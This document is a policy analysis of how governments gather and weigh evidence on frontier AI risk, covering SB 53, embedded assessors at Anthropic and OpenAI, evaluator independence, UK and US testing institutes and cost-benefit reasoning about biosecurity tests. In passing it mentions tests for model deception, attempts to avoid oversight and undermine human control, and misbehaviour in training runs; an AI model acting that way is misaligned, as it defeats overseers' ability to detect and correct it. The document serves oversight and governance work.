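In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July.

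The review was part of a larger project, which METR describes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers, but METR did not try the models itself. Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been up to late 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

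Anthropic allowed METR to publish METR's main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. An official reading the assessment can therefore see roughly what is missing, but has to trust METR's judgement of what the missing evidence means.

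### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, the leading disclosure law in the United States, followed a failed attempt to pass a stricter bill. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut down the most powerful models (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A group of experts then proposed a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, companies design their own precautions but must disclose them.

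The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it gives most of the duties to those with annual revenue above $500m. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definitions that decide who is covered. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that in the final version the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature, so if a small company built a dangerous model cheaply, the law might not apply to it for some time.

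Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and update it every year. They must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially changed model. The main concern is catastrophic risk, which Brookings, a Washington think tank, summarises as the possibility of more than 50 deaths or $1bn in damage. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would weaken security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

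Large developers give some information only to the state of California. They report incidents to its Office of Emergency Services and also send it summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

The attorney general can seek up to $1m for each violation, such as failing to publish a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaching the company's own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500m, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of that revenue, and the share is far smaller for the leading developers. The embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably deter companies more than the fine.

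SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Selective wording might also be allowed, because the law excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A developer whose central estimate was just under 2 could argue that "not yet by a factor of 2" met that standard.

Employees may be the only people who know that a document is misleading. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the problem might have to rely on more general employment law.

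### The Carnegie study of SB 53

In November 2026, a year after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a study by Ziosi and colleagues on how to put the law into practice. They see the law as a first step and a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because disclosures now can inform stricter or looser rules later. They recommend that California strengthen the supply of people and organisations able to evaluate models, ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. California still has to work out how much detail a framework should contain and how officials should sort urgent incident reports from minor ones.

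Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about loss of control are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI developers who read rival companies' system cards and risk reports for practical methods, and who generally find too little detail to be much help. State officials are unlikely to work out how a safeguard works from these documents if engineers at a rival company cannot.

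Several people who worked on the Carnegie study have since moved to organisations with an interest in its subject. One member of the writing group joined Anthropic, another joined the California office that receives the reports, and an adviser joined OpenAI. These moves show how few experts in this field stay independent of both the companies and the state.

### Short tests and audits

In a short contracted test, an outside team receives a model for a limited time, often just before release, and applies its own methods. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. Outside tests of GPT-5 covered deception, attempts to avoid oversight, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking, among other things. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which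 leaves OpenAI to decide which findings readers will see.

These tests also come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a dangerous model may have been in use inside the company for some time before its release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers cannot examine by sending questions to a model. Apollo concludes that tests of the finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

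An audit examines the company as well as the model. Auditors compare the company's records and practices with criteria set beforehand. This works well when the criteria are clear, but in September Cotra argued that auditing for loss-of-control risk was premature because nobody had settled how to measure it. She thinks outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can also judge the quality of their work.

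California has passed two laws on AI audits, but neither requires developers to undergo one. SB 813 creates state-credentialed auditors. If someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit under the law can count in the company's favour, though not decisively. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029 and to meet independence standards. In September 2026, Governor Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory verification and embedded auditors by mid-November.

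### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors work inside a developer for weeks or months and see material that outsiders normally cannot. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both companies had signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with external evaluators.

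The table draws on announcements by the companies and the assessors, and on the OpenAI terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Who may publish or redact |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | METR publishes; Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
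| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
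| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | Transluce publishes, but nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible when attackers could exploit the flaw. But if the finding concerns whether a model should be released at all, the delay could keep it from the public until after the release.

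Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on each request for further access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report, including the findings on internal models. The committee is more independent than the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but it is still part of OpenAI's structure.

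Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR also accepted no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used OpenAI's models for free. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in a developer they assess or depend on it financially. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role at OpenAI looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5bn and that Goodfire declined.

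OpenAI gives assessors less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

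### Whether the evaluators are independent

Developers have an interest in concluding that their models are safe. A bad result can delay a release while a competitor goes ahead, and many employees own shares whose value depends on releases. These incentives can affect the evidence even if nobody lies. Staff can choose an easier test, interpret a borderline score generously, or stop testing once they get a reassuring result.

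Paying or inviting outsiders does not remove the problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

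METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. It said publicly that Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.6 was inadequate, found the miscounted answer, and questioned whether later models had stayed below the early-warning threshold. But both times it accepted the company's overall conclusion that the risk was low or very low. The harder test will come when METR thinks a model is too dangerous and the company wants to continue.

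The strongest argument for using company evidence is that much of it would not exist otherwise. Only developers have the training records, the unreleased models and the staff who know how both work. Anthropic also argues that it cannot publish everything, because some details would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. These are good reasons for governments to use the evidence, but they do not make the companies' interpretations more reliable. A government could start from a developer's measurements and insist that someone else interpret them.

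### Finding false or selective claims

Raw data are the best check on a false number. METR found the missing survey answer because it had seen more than Anthropic's summary.

Selective reporting is harder to find, since every published number may be correct. If a test detects a dangerous ability half the time, a developer that runs it five times on a model with that ability has a 97% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. An outsider could reproduce that result and still be misled. Assessors need a complete list of the tests the developer ran, including those it abandoned, and preferably a plan written before anyone saw the results. They can also choose and run their own tests, as CAISI did with DeepSeek.

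Assessors can compare the public and private versions of a report to find wording that is more reassuring than the company's own estimate. But to find a failure the company has missed, such as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters, they have to search records of what the models and safeguards did. METR's work at OpenAI is promising because METR will look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the training run.

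A company that deliberately hid evidence could defeat most of these checks, because it decides what assessors see. Assessors would probably depend on an employee to tell them something was missing. Under Apollo's agreement, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule may protect trade secrets, but it would also discourage the employees whom assessors most need to hear from. A confidential channel to a regulator would help, especially if the regulator could demand the unredacted records that SB 53 requires companies to keep.

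## Inquiries, consultations and audits of public capacity

Laws such as SB 53 require companies to hand over documents about their models, but a government also needs people who can understand them. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Britain's AI minister compared this problem with the early factory laws, which achieved little until 1833, when Britain created an inspectorate to enforce them. It started with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

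Evidence about a state's own abilities comes mainly from public audits and from inquiries, in which legislators question witnesses. Consultations, in which a department asks the public for comments, also show what information reaches officials and who supplies it.

### How a Commons committee took evidence

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has 11 members from three parties, published its report *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It had opened its inquiry on 13 October with three panels in one sitting, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how the companies work with AISI. AISI and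 senior officials appeared last.

Because of this order, the companies had to answer specific criticisms in public on the same day. Testimony is still a weak way to establish technical facts. People who resign over safety are not a representative sample of a company's staff, the companies choose who speaks for them, and MPs cannot test a model themselves. The committee supports its main claim, that frontier AI is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks, with witnesses' answers rather than measurements. That is reasonable for a political judgement, but a minister who wanted to know how fast the models are improving would learn more from AISI's tests.

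The MPs agreed their report four weeks after the sitting, though they also drew on a hearing in April. The report was timely because the summer's break-ins were recent, but the committee had little time to check what it had heard. The committee describes the report as the first of a series.

### The ten gaps

The first gap the committee identified is that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Test results therefore have no agreed consequence. If a model completes a simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, AISI can report that to ministers, but nobody has decided whether that rate is too high.

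Five of the gaps concern what the government can find out:

- It has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
- Nobody independent has to verify developers' safety claims.
- Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
- They do not have to report incidents.
- Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The other four concern control over developers. The committee found too few controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally, and no power to restrict or halt a deployment. It also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models, and better ways for people harmed to obtain redress.

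The committee praises AISI's work but says it has depended on voluntary cooperation and on AISI's ability to attract skilled people. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge AISI highly effective, since it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and recruited top technical staff on lower salaries than companies pay. But they also think its way of working is under threat because it depends on developers' goodwill.

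A statutory power to demand models would probably help, though a foreign developer could respond by keeping its model out of Britain, as ministers fear. The power could be worth having even if AISI rarely used it, because developers would have more reason to offer their models if they knew AISI could demand them.

The committee doubts that any single law would close all ten gaps. It suggests combining targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also makes an economic case, citing OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to Britain's productivity growth. The committee argues that Britain will get these benefits only if people trust AI, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. The link between trust and economic benefit is plausible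 but hard to measure, since people also use products they distrust.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners, flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, or recognises faces in public places. AISI's tests of frontier models would not catch most of these problems, so even a country with an excellent testing institute could leave people with nowhere to complain about them.

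In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also questioned the position of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford chairs ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI, and had accepted what Onwurah called a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She described this as a clear conflict of interest and asked how the government had assessed it.

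### Who brings evidence to American regulators

US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before finalizing it. They also ask for information earlier in the process. Because anyone can reply, some researchers worry about "information capture", where companies submit so much technical material that they gain control over the decision.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 consultations by 10 federal agencies. All were closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The consultations drew 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, then removed near-identical campaign letters and files without usable text. That left 2,664 comments, including 709 from businesses.

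The researchers used a language model to pick out the citations and compared its output with comments that people had marked by hand. The model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their form, and 80% to 82% of what it extracted was correct. The researchers then sorted the cited sources into research articles, government resources, legal sources and websites. Because longer comments contain more citations, they compared groups at equal comment length.

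The table's second column gives the expected number of citations in a comment of typical length, calculated from the study's ratios. The other columns show how often each group cited a kind of source, as a multiple of the rate for businesses.

| Commenter | Citations per comment | Research articles | Government resources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | No clear difference | 2.3 | 3.3 |
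| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 | 3.4 | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, and cited 83% fewer research articles, so they did not overwhelm officials with research. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators. They note that companies can also seek influence through lobbying, the press and congressional testimony. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited far more law than the companies did, so companies may leave the legal arguments to them.

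The study's title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who called experts "issue advocates" if they argue for a particular policy and "honest brokers" if they widen the range of options. Tran and colleagues class businesses as issue advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers, because the civil society groups cited every kind of source more often. They think universities and government bodies are closer to a third role, the "science arbiter", who supplies facts on request.

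The data do not really support these labels. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policies a comment supported or how it used its sources. A campaign group that cites nine studies, all supporting its own position, is still an advocate. A count of citations would also miss unpublished internal test records, which may be a developer's most valuable evidence. The study shows that universities cite far more published science than businesses do, but not who presents the evidence fairly.

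Its results on self-citation may be more useful to officials. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, but just 38 produced 55% of the self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. An official looking for one-sided evidence should therefore check for repeated self-citation by all kinds of organisations, not just industry.

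Officials also cannot assume that cited research has been peer reviewed. About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not differ clearly between groups. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. An agency therefore needs staff who can judge a paper for themselves.

Even good evidence may not change a rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love, who analyzed 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often acknowledge comments to protect a rule in court.

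### What £80m a year can buy

Britain employs over a hundred technical experts at AISI, according to Narayan. Constantin reported that the MI6 chief put AISI's budget at 0.004% of world spending on AI, or £1 for every £25,000.

The ratio compares the budget of a single institute in one country with AI spending of every kind worldwide. That budget excludes the similar bodies that Cavanaugh and Camilleri count in 10 other countries, as well as safety work in universities and companies. The ratio can also change when public capacity does not. If an investment crash halved world spending, AISI's share would double even if its budget stayed the same.

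At the prices AISI has published, a cyber evaluation with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each costs about $10,000 in computing. AISI's £80m ($104m at $1.30 to the pound) would cover about 10,000 such evaluations if it spent money on nothing else. Computing for routine tests is therefore unlikely to be the main constraint. Harder tests and trials with people cost much more, and AISI has to compete for staff with companies that pay higher salaries.

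Funding does not give an institute legal authority either. AISI and CAISSI need developers' consent for access, while the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, can penalise developers that refuse it. A small regulator with a right of access might learn more about a reluctant company than a large institute without one, though it would still need staff who could interpret the information.

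Public auditors, such as the National Audit Office, could assess capacity more directly than a spending ratio does. At AISI, useful figures would include how many models it asked to test before release, how many developers agreed, how long the testers had, and how many technical posts were vacant. An auditor could also check whether anything changed after AISI reported a problem. If AISI had the staff to test 20 models a year, more money would not lead to more testing if developers gave it early access to only 12, but it might if they offered 30.

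### CAISSI in 2026

The American centre is much smaller than AISI. Congress allocated it up to $10m for the 2026 fiscal year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, puts this at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, although at $1.30 to the pound it is closer to one-tenth.

CAISI also had an unstable year. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has since also served as acting director. Other staff have left too.

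By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The centre and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that summer, so the halt either began after that or did not cover every report. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might want this partly because a respected federal tester could reassure customers and might weaken the case for separate rules in each state.

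In November, two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. Critics fear that political officials could change or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since officials have more reason to care about the centre's findings if it has more influence over policy. The former officials' account does not show that anyone has altered a result.

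In September, President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not said how it will monitor them. CAISSI would be an obvious choice, but it would struggle to do this well without a permanent director. If it did not publish its findings, the public could not tell whether companies were keeping their promises.

A House bill would write the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee backed the bill unanimously in June. The bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20m a year for it from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

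Obernolte called $20m "insufficient" and proposed $100m, roughly AISI's budget, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, because the right number was also unclear. The cap may matter more than the budget, because a centre that cannot hire enough specialists will have trouble using extra money well.

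Establishing the centre in law would make it harder for a president to close it or change its purpose, and Congress could require it to publish. But the White House could still influence the staff. To prevent that, the law would probably also need to protect the director from dismissal without good cause, or give Congress direct access to the full results.

The committee also voted 29 to 0 to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The programme began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and tools. It could strengthen independent assessment outside government, because academics often cannot afford to work with large models.

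### Whether governments should publish their test results

Some secrecy is justified. A report that ranks models by how well they break into networks also shows criminals which one to use, and details of a successful attack could help them repeat it. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless. A foreign government could learn which threats American testers can and cannot detect. Developers may also share more with an institute that keeps their secrets.

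But outsiders cannot find mistakes in a test they have not seen. When CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged, readers could trace most of the difference to the choice of tests, because CAISI had published its scores and methods. If it had published only its headline result, readers would have had to decide which side to trust. Other laboratories also cannot notice a poor choice of software or computing budget if an institute publishes nothing.

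Secrecy also makes political interference harder to detect. If CAISSI published results regularly, a missing report or a sudden change of method would attract attention. When it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether officials suppressed a result or the test never took place.

The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the data with the public and set standards. The comparison is weaker for AI results that could help an attacker, since publishing crash data does not help anyone cause a crash. It works better for tests of whether a model cheats, gives bad medical advice or ignores instructions, because publishing those results carries little risk.

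The security argument against publication is mostly about details, such as the test questions and the attack code. An institute can withhold these and still publish the model's name, the type of task, the number of attempts and the success rate. AISI did roughly this with Claude Mythos Preview. Where even a score would be dangerous, the institute could delay it until the developer has fixed the problem, and show the full report to a small group of legislators and outside scientists with security clearance. The institute would then have to justify each omission, but this would restrict publication much less than a general halt.

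## How governments weigh the evidence and how much they ask for

Officials who have seen the test results still have to decide how much proof to require before acting. This is hardest when good evidence seems to conflict, as it does on biological weapons. In the Massachusetts laboratory trial of summer 2025, AI gave novices no significant help with the core tasks of making a virus. But OpenAI and Anthropic both treat their newest models as if they could help people with little training make biological weapons, and restrict the models accordingly.

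### How both biology findings can be right

Models have improved since the trial. In a September 2026 report quoted by the Florida radio station WDBO, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the evidence is no longer certain for its current models.

Newer models can't be the whole explanation, though. Anthropic had already introduced stricter safeguards against biological misuse when it released Claude Opus 4, which Hong and colleagues let their AI group use. The company and the researchers seem to have reached opposite conclusions about the model.

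Hong and colleagues measured whether novices could finish practical work in a laboratory, whereas Anthropic gave people two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, participants using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, while those with only the internet scored 25%. All of them still made critical errors. A model can therefore greatly improve a plan without enabling anyone to carry it out.

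Anthropic and Hong and colleagues also used different standards of proof. Anthropic had set a warning level of 2.8 times the control group's score, and Claude Opus 4 reached only 2.53 times. The company added the safeguards anyway, because it could no longer "confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Hong and colleagues looked for positive evidence that AI helped and did not find it on their main measure. Their result was compatible with AI doubling the success rate, so it was accurate to say both that they found no significant effect and that they could not rule out an effect.

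The people governments worry about may also differ from the people in the trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Anthropic saw something similar when experts tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. The model made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures, and users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors. Anthropic thought that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but the trial did not study such attackers.

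A developer can build caution into its scoring. GPT-6 Astra refuses some dangerous questions, which could hide the extent of its knowledge, so in its assessment OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Warning level | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing virology experiments, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
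| Knowledge that usually comes from hands-on experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes three of the four warning levels in the last column but only two in the column before it. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative. It decided to treat the model "precautionarily" as able to give novices meaningful help, but said laboratory trials might change this. The classification does not establish that Astra has helped, or would help, a novice make a weapon.

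Some of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people find hard to learn from text. If making a virus depends on it, a model's good advice is less dangerous. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that relying on this barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One bomb-maker is limited evidence about viruses, and the laboratory trial supports both sides. Novices grew cells more easily than Hong and colleagues had expected, given that people usually learn this skill from a mentor, but few assembled the DNA.

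### When a rule is worth its cost

A simple way to decide whether to adopt a rule is to compare its expected benefit with its cost. The rule is worthwhile when

p × r × H > C,

where p is the probability that the risk is real, r is the share of the harm that the rule would prevent, H is the size of the harm if the risk is real, and C is the cost of the rule.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would do $100bn of harm, and a rule that costs $3bn would prevent half of it. The rule's expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × $100bn = $5bn, so it is worthwhile. It would remain worthwhile as long as the chance that the model is dangerous was above 3/(0.5 × 100), or 6%.

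Now suppose an institute runs a test that catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, and the model passes. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous, and 40 of those would pass. Of the 900 safe models, 720 would pass. So 40 of the 760 models that pass are dangerous, and p falls to 5.3%. The expected benefit is now about $2.6bn, which no longer justifies the rule.

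If the test catches only 30 of the 100 dangerous models, the other 70 pass along with the 720 safe ones. After a clean result, p is still 8.9% and the expected benefit is $4.4bn, so the government should still adopt the rule. The test is no use for this decision, because the government would adopt the rule whether the model passed or failed. In this example, a clean result changes the decision only if the test catches at least 54% of dangerous models.

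The same calculation can show how reassuring the laboratory trial should be. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled a novice's odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. Suppose the government again starts with a p of 10% and assumes that such a trial gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If it considers doubled odds dangerous, the finding of no significant difference lowers p to 7.0%, which is still high enough to justify the rule. If it considers only tripled odds dangerous, p falls to 3.1%, which is too low to justify it. Both figures should be a little lower, because the AI group did slightly worse than the control group on the main measure. Officials must decide how much uplift is too much before they can say whether the trial is reassuring, and Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on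 that.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but a government can also wait for a test result. In the example, a government without the better test adopts the rule and expects a net gain of $2bn. With the test, it adopts the rule only if the test flags the model, which happens 24% of the time. In those cases p is 25% and the expected net gain is $9.5bn, so the average gain is 0.24 × 9.5 = $2.28bn. The test result is therefore worth $0.28bn, but waiting for it brings no advantage if more than about 9% of the preventable harm would occur in the meantime.

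The formula also does not distinguish mistakes that a government can correct from those it cannot. Because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, while Parliament can repeal a bad rule, a government has reason to ask for less evidence before restricting such a release. But a rule can also have effects that are hard to reverse, since a company that has moved its research abroad may not come back after a repeal.

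The calculation also doesn't account for who bears the costs. Developers and their customers would bear most of the cost of the rule, while the victims of an attack might never have used the model. Many people would accept a rule that cost somewhat more than it saved if it protected strangers from a danger they had not chosen.

Extreme harms pose the greatest difficulty. Anthropic's February risk report cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16tn. A rule costing $3bn that would halve the risk of another disaster of that size is worthwhile if the disaster's probability is above roughly 1 in 2,700. No trial with 153 people could show that the probability was lower than that. This is why Anthropic could describe the danger of its models helping to make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and still consider it a priority. People who want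 firmer evidence object that a formula that justifies action at such low probabilities could justify a great many rules.

### The case for waiting

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning those it adds to the risks of existing computer systems. He thinks discussion of these marginal risks still consists mostly of research questions and hypotheticals. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects this and similar statements to criticise them.

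The best argument for waiting is that nobody knows p. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. If they are right, the 10% in the example above can only be a guess, and a government could justify almost any rule by guessing higher. The costs of regulation are easier to foresee. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 because they saw a lack of scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties and worried that the bill would damage American competitiveness. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he also said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

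This is a serious objection to false precision, but it does not show that waiting is safer. A government that declines to act in the example behaves as if p were below 6%, and it has no past cases to support that either. The objection is also weaker for risks where evidence has since accumulated. AI hacking is no longer hypothetical after the break-ins of 2026, but a biological attack made possible by AI still is.

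People who ask for evidence can also mean different things by it, and some mean harm that has already happened. Bommasani defines rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods, including theory, evaluations and simulations. By this standard, a well-documented test can count as evidence before anyone is hurt. A developer's redacted report would be less likely to qualify, because outsiders cannot repeat its measurements.

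### The case for acting early

People who favour early action think some harms would be too large or too sudden to learn from. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that even a modest increase in the risk of a biological attack should be a high priority, because robust defences are hard to build and an attack might come without warning.

Casper and colleagues add that a good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986. Even a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would have a 39% chance of completing nine in a row. Casper and colleagues say the successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Challenger is therefore a better argument for heeding existing warnings than for acting without any.

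Developers have adopted a version of this position in their own safety frameworks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that it had reached its critical level of cyber capability. The next month it concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, it would have had several fewer weeks to prepare.

This standard shifts the burden of proof from critics to the developer, which must show that its model is not dangerous. The developer is well placed to do this because it holds most of the evidence. But testing can never completely rule out danger, so a government that applied the standard strictly might never allow a release. Caution can also restrict legitimate users. Anthropic limits access to some of Mythos 5.1's biology skills for dual-use research, which could serve medicine as well as weapons, even though it judged that the model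 had not crossed its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. A company can relax such limits quickly when new evidence arrives, but a legislature may take years to amend a law.

### Rules that produce evidence

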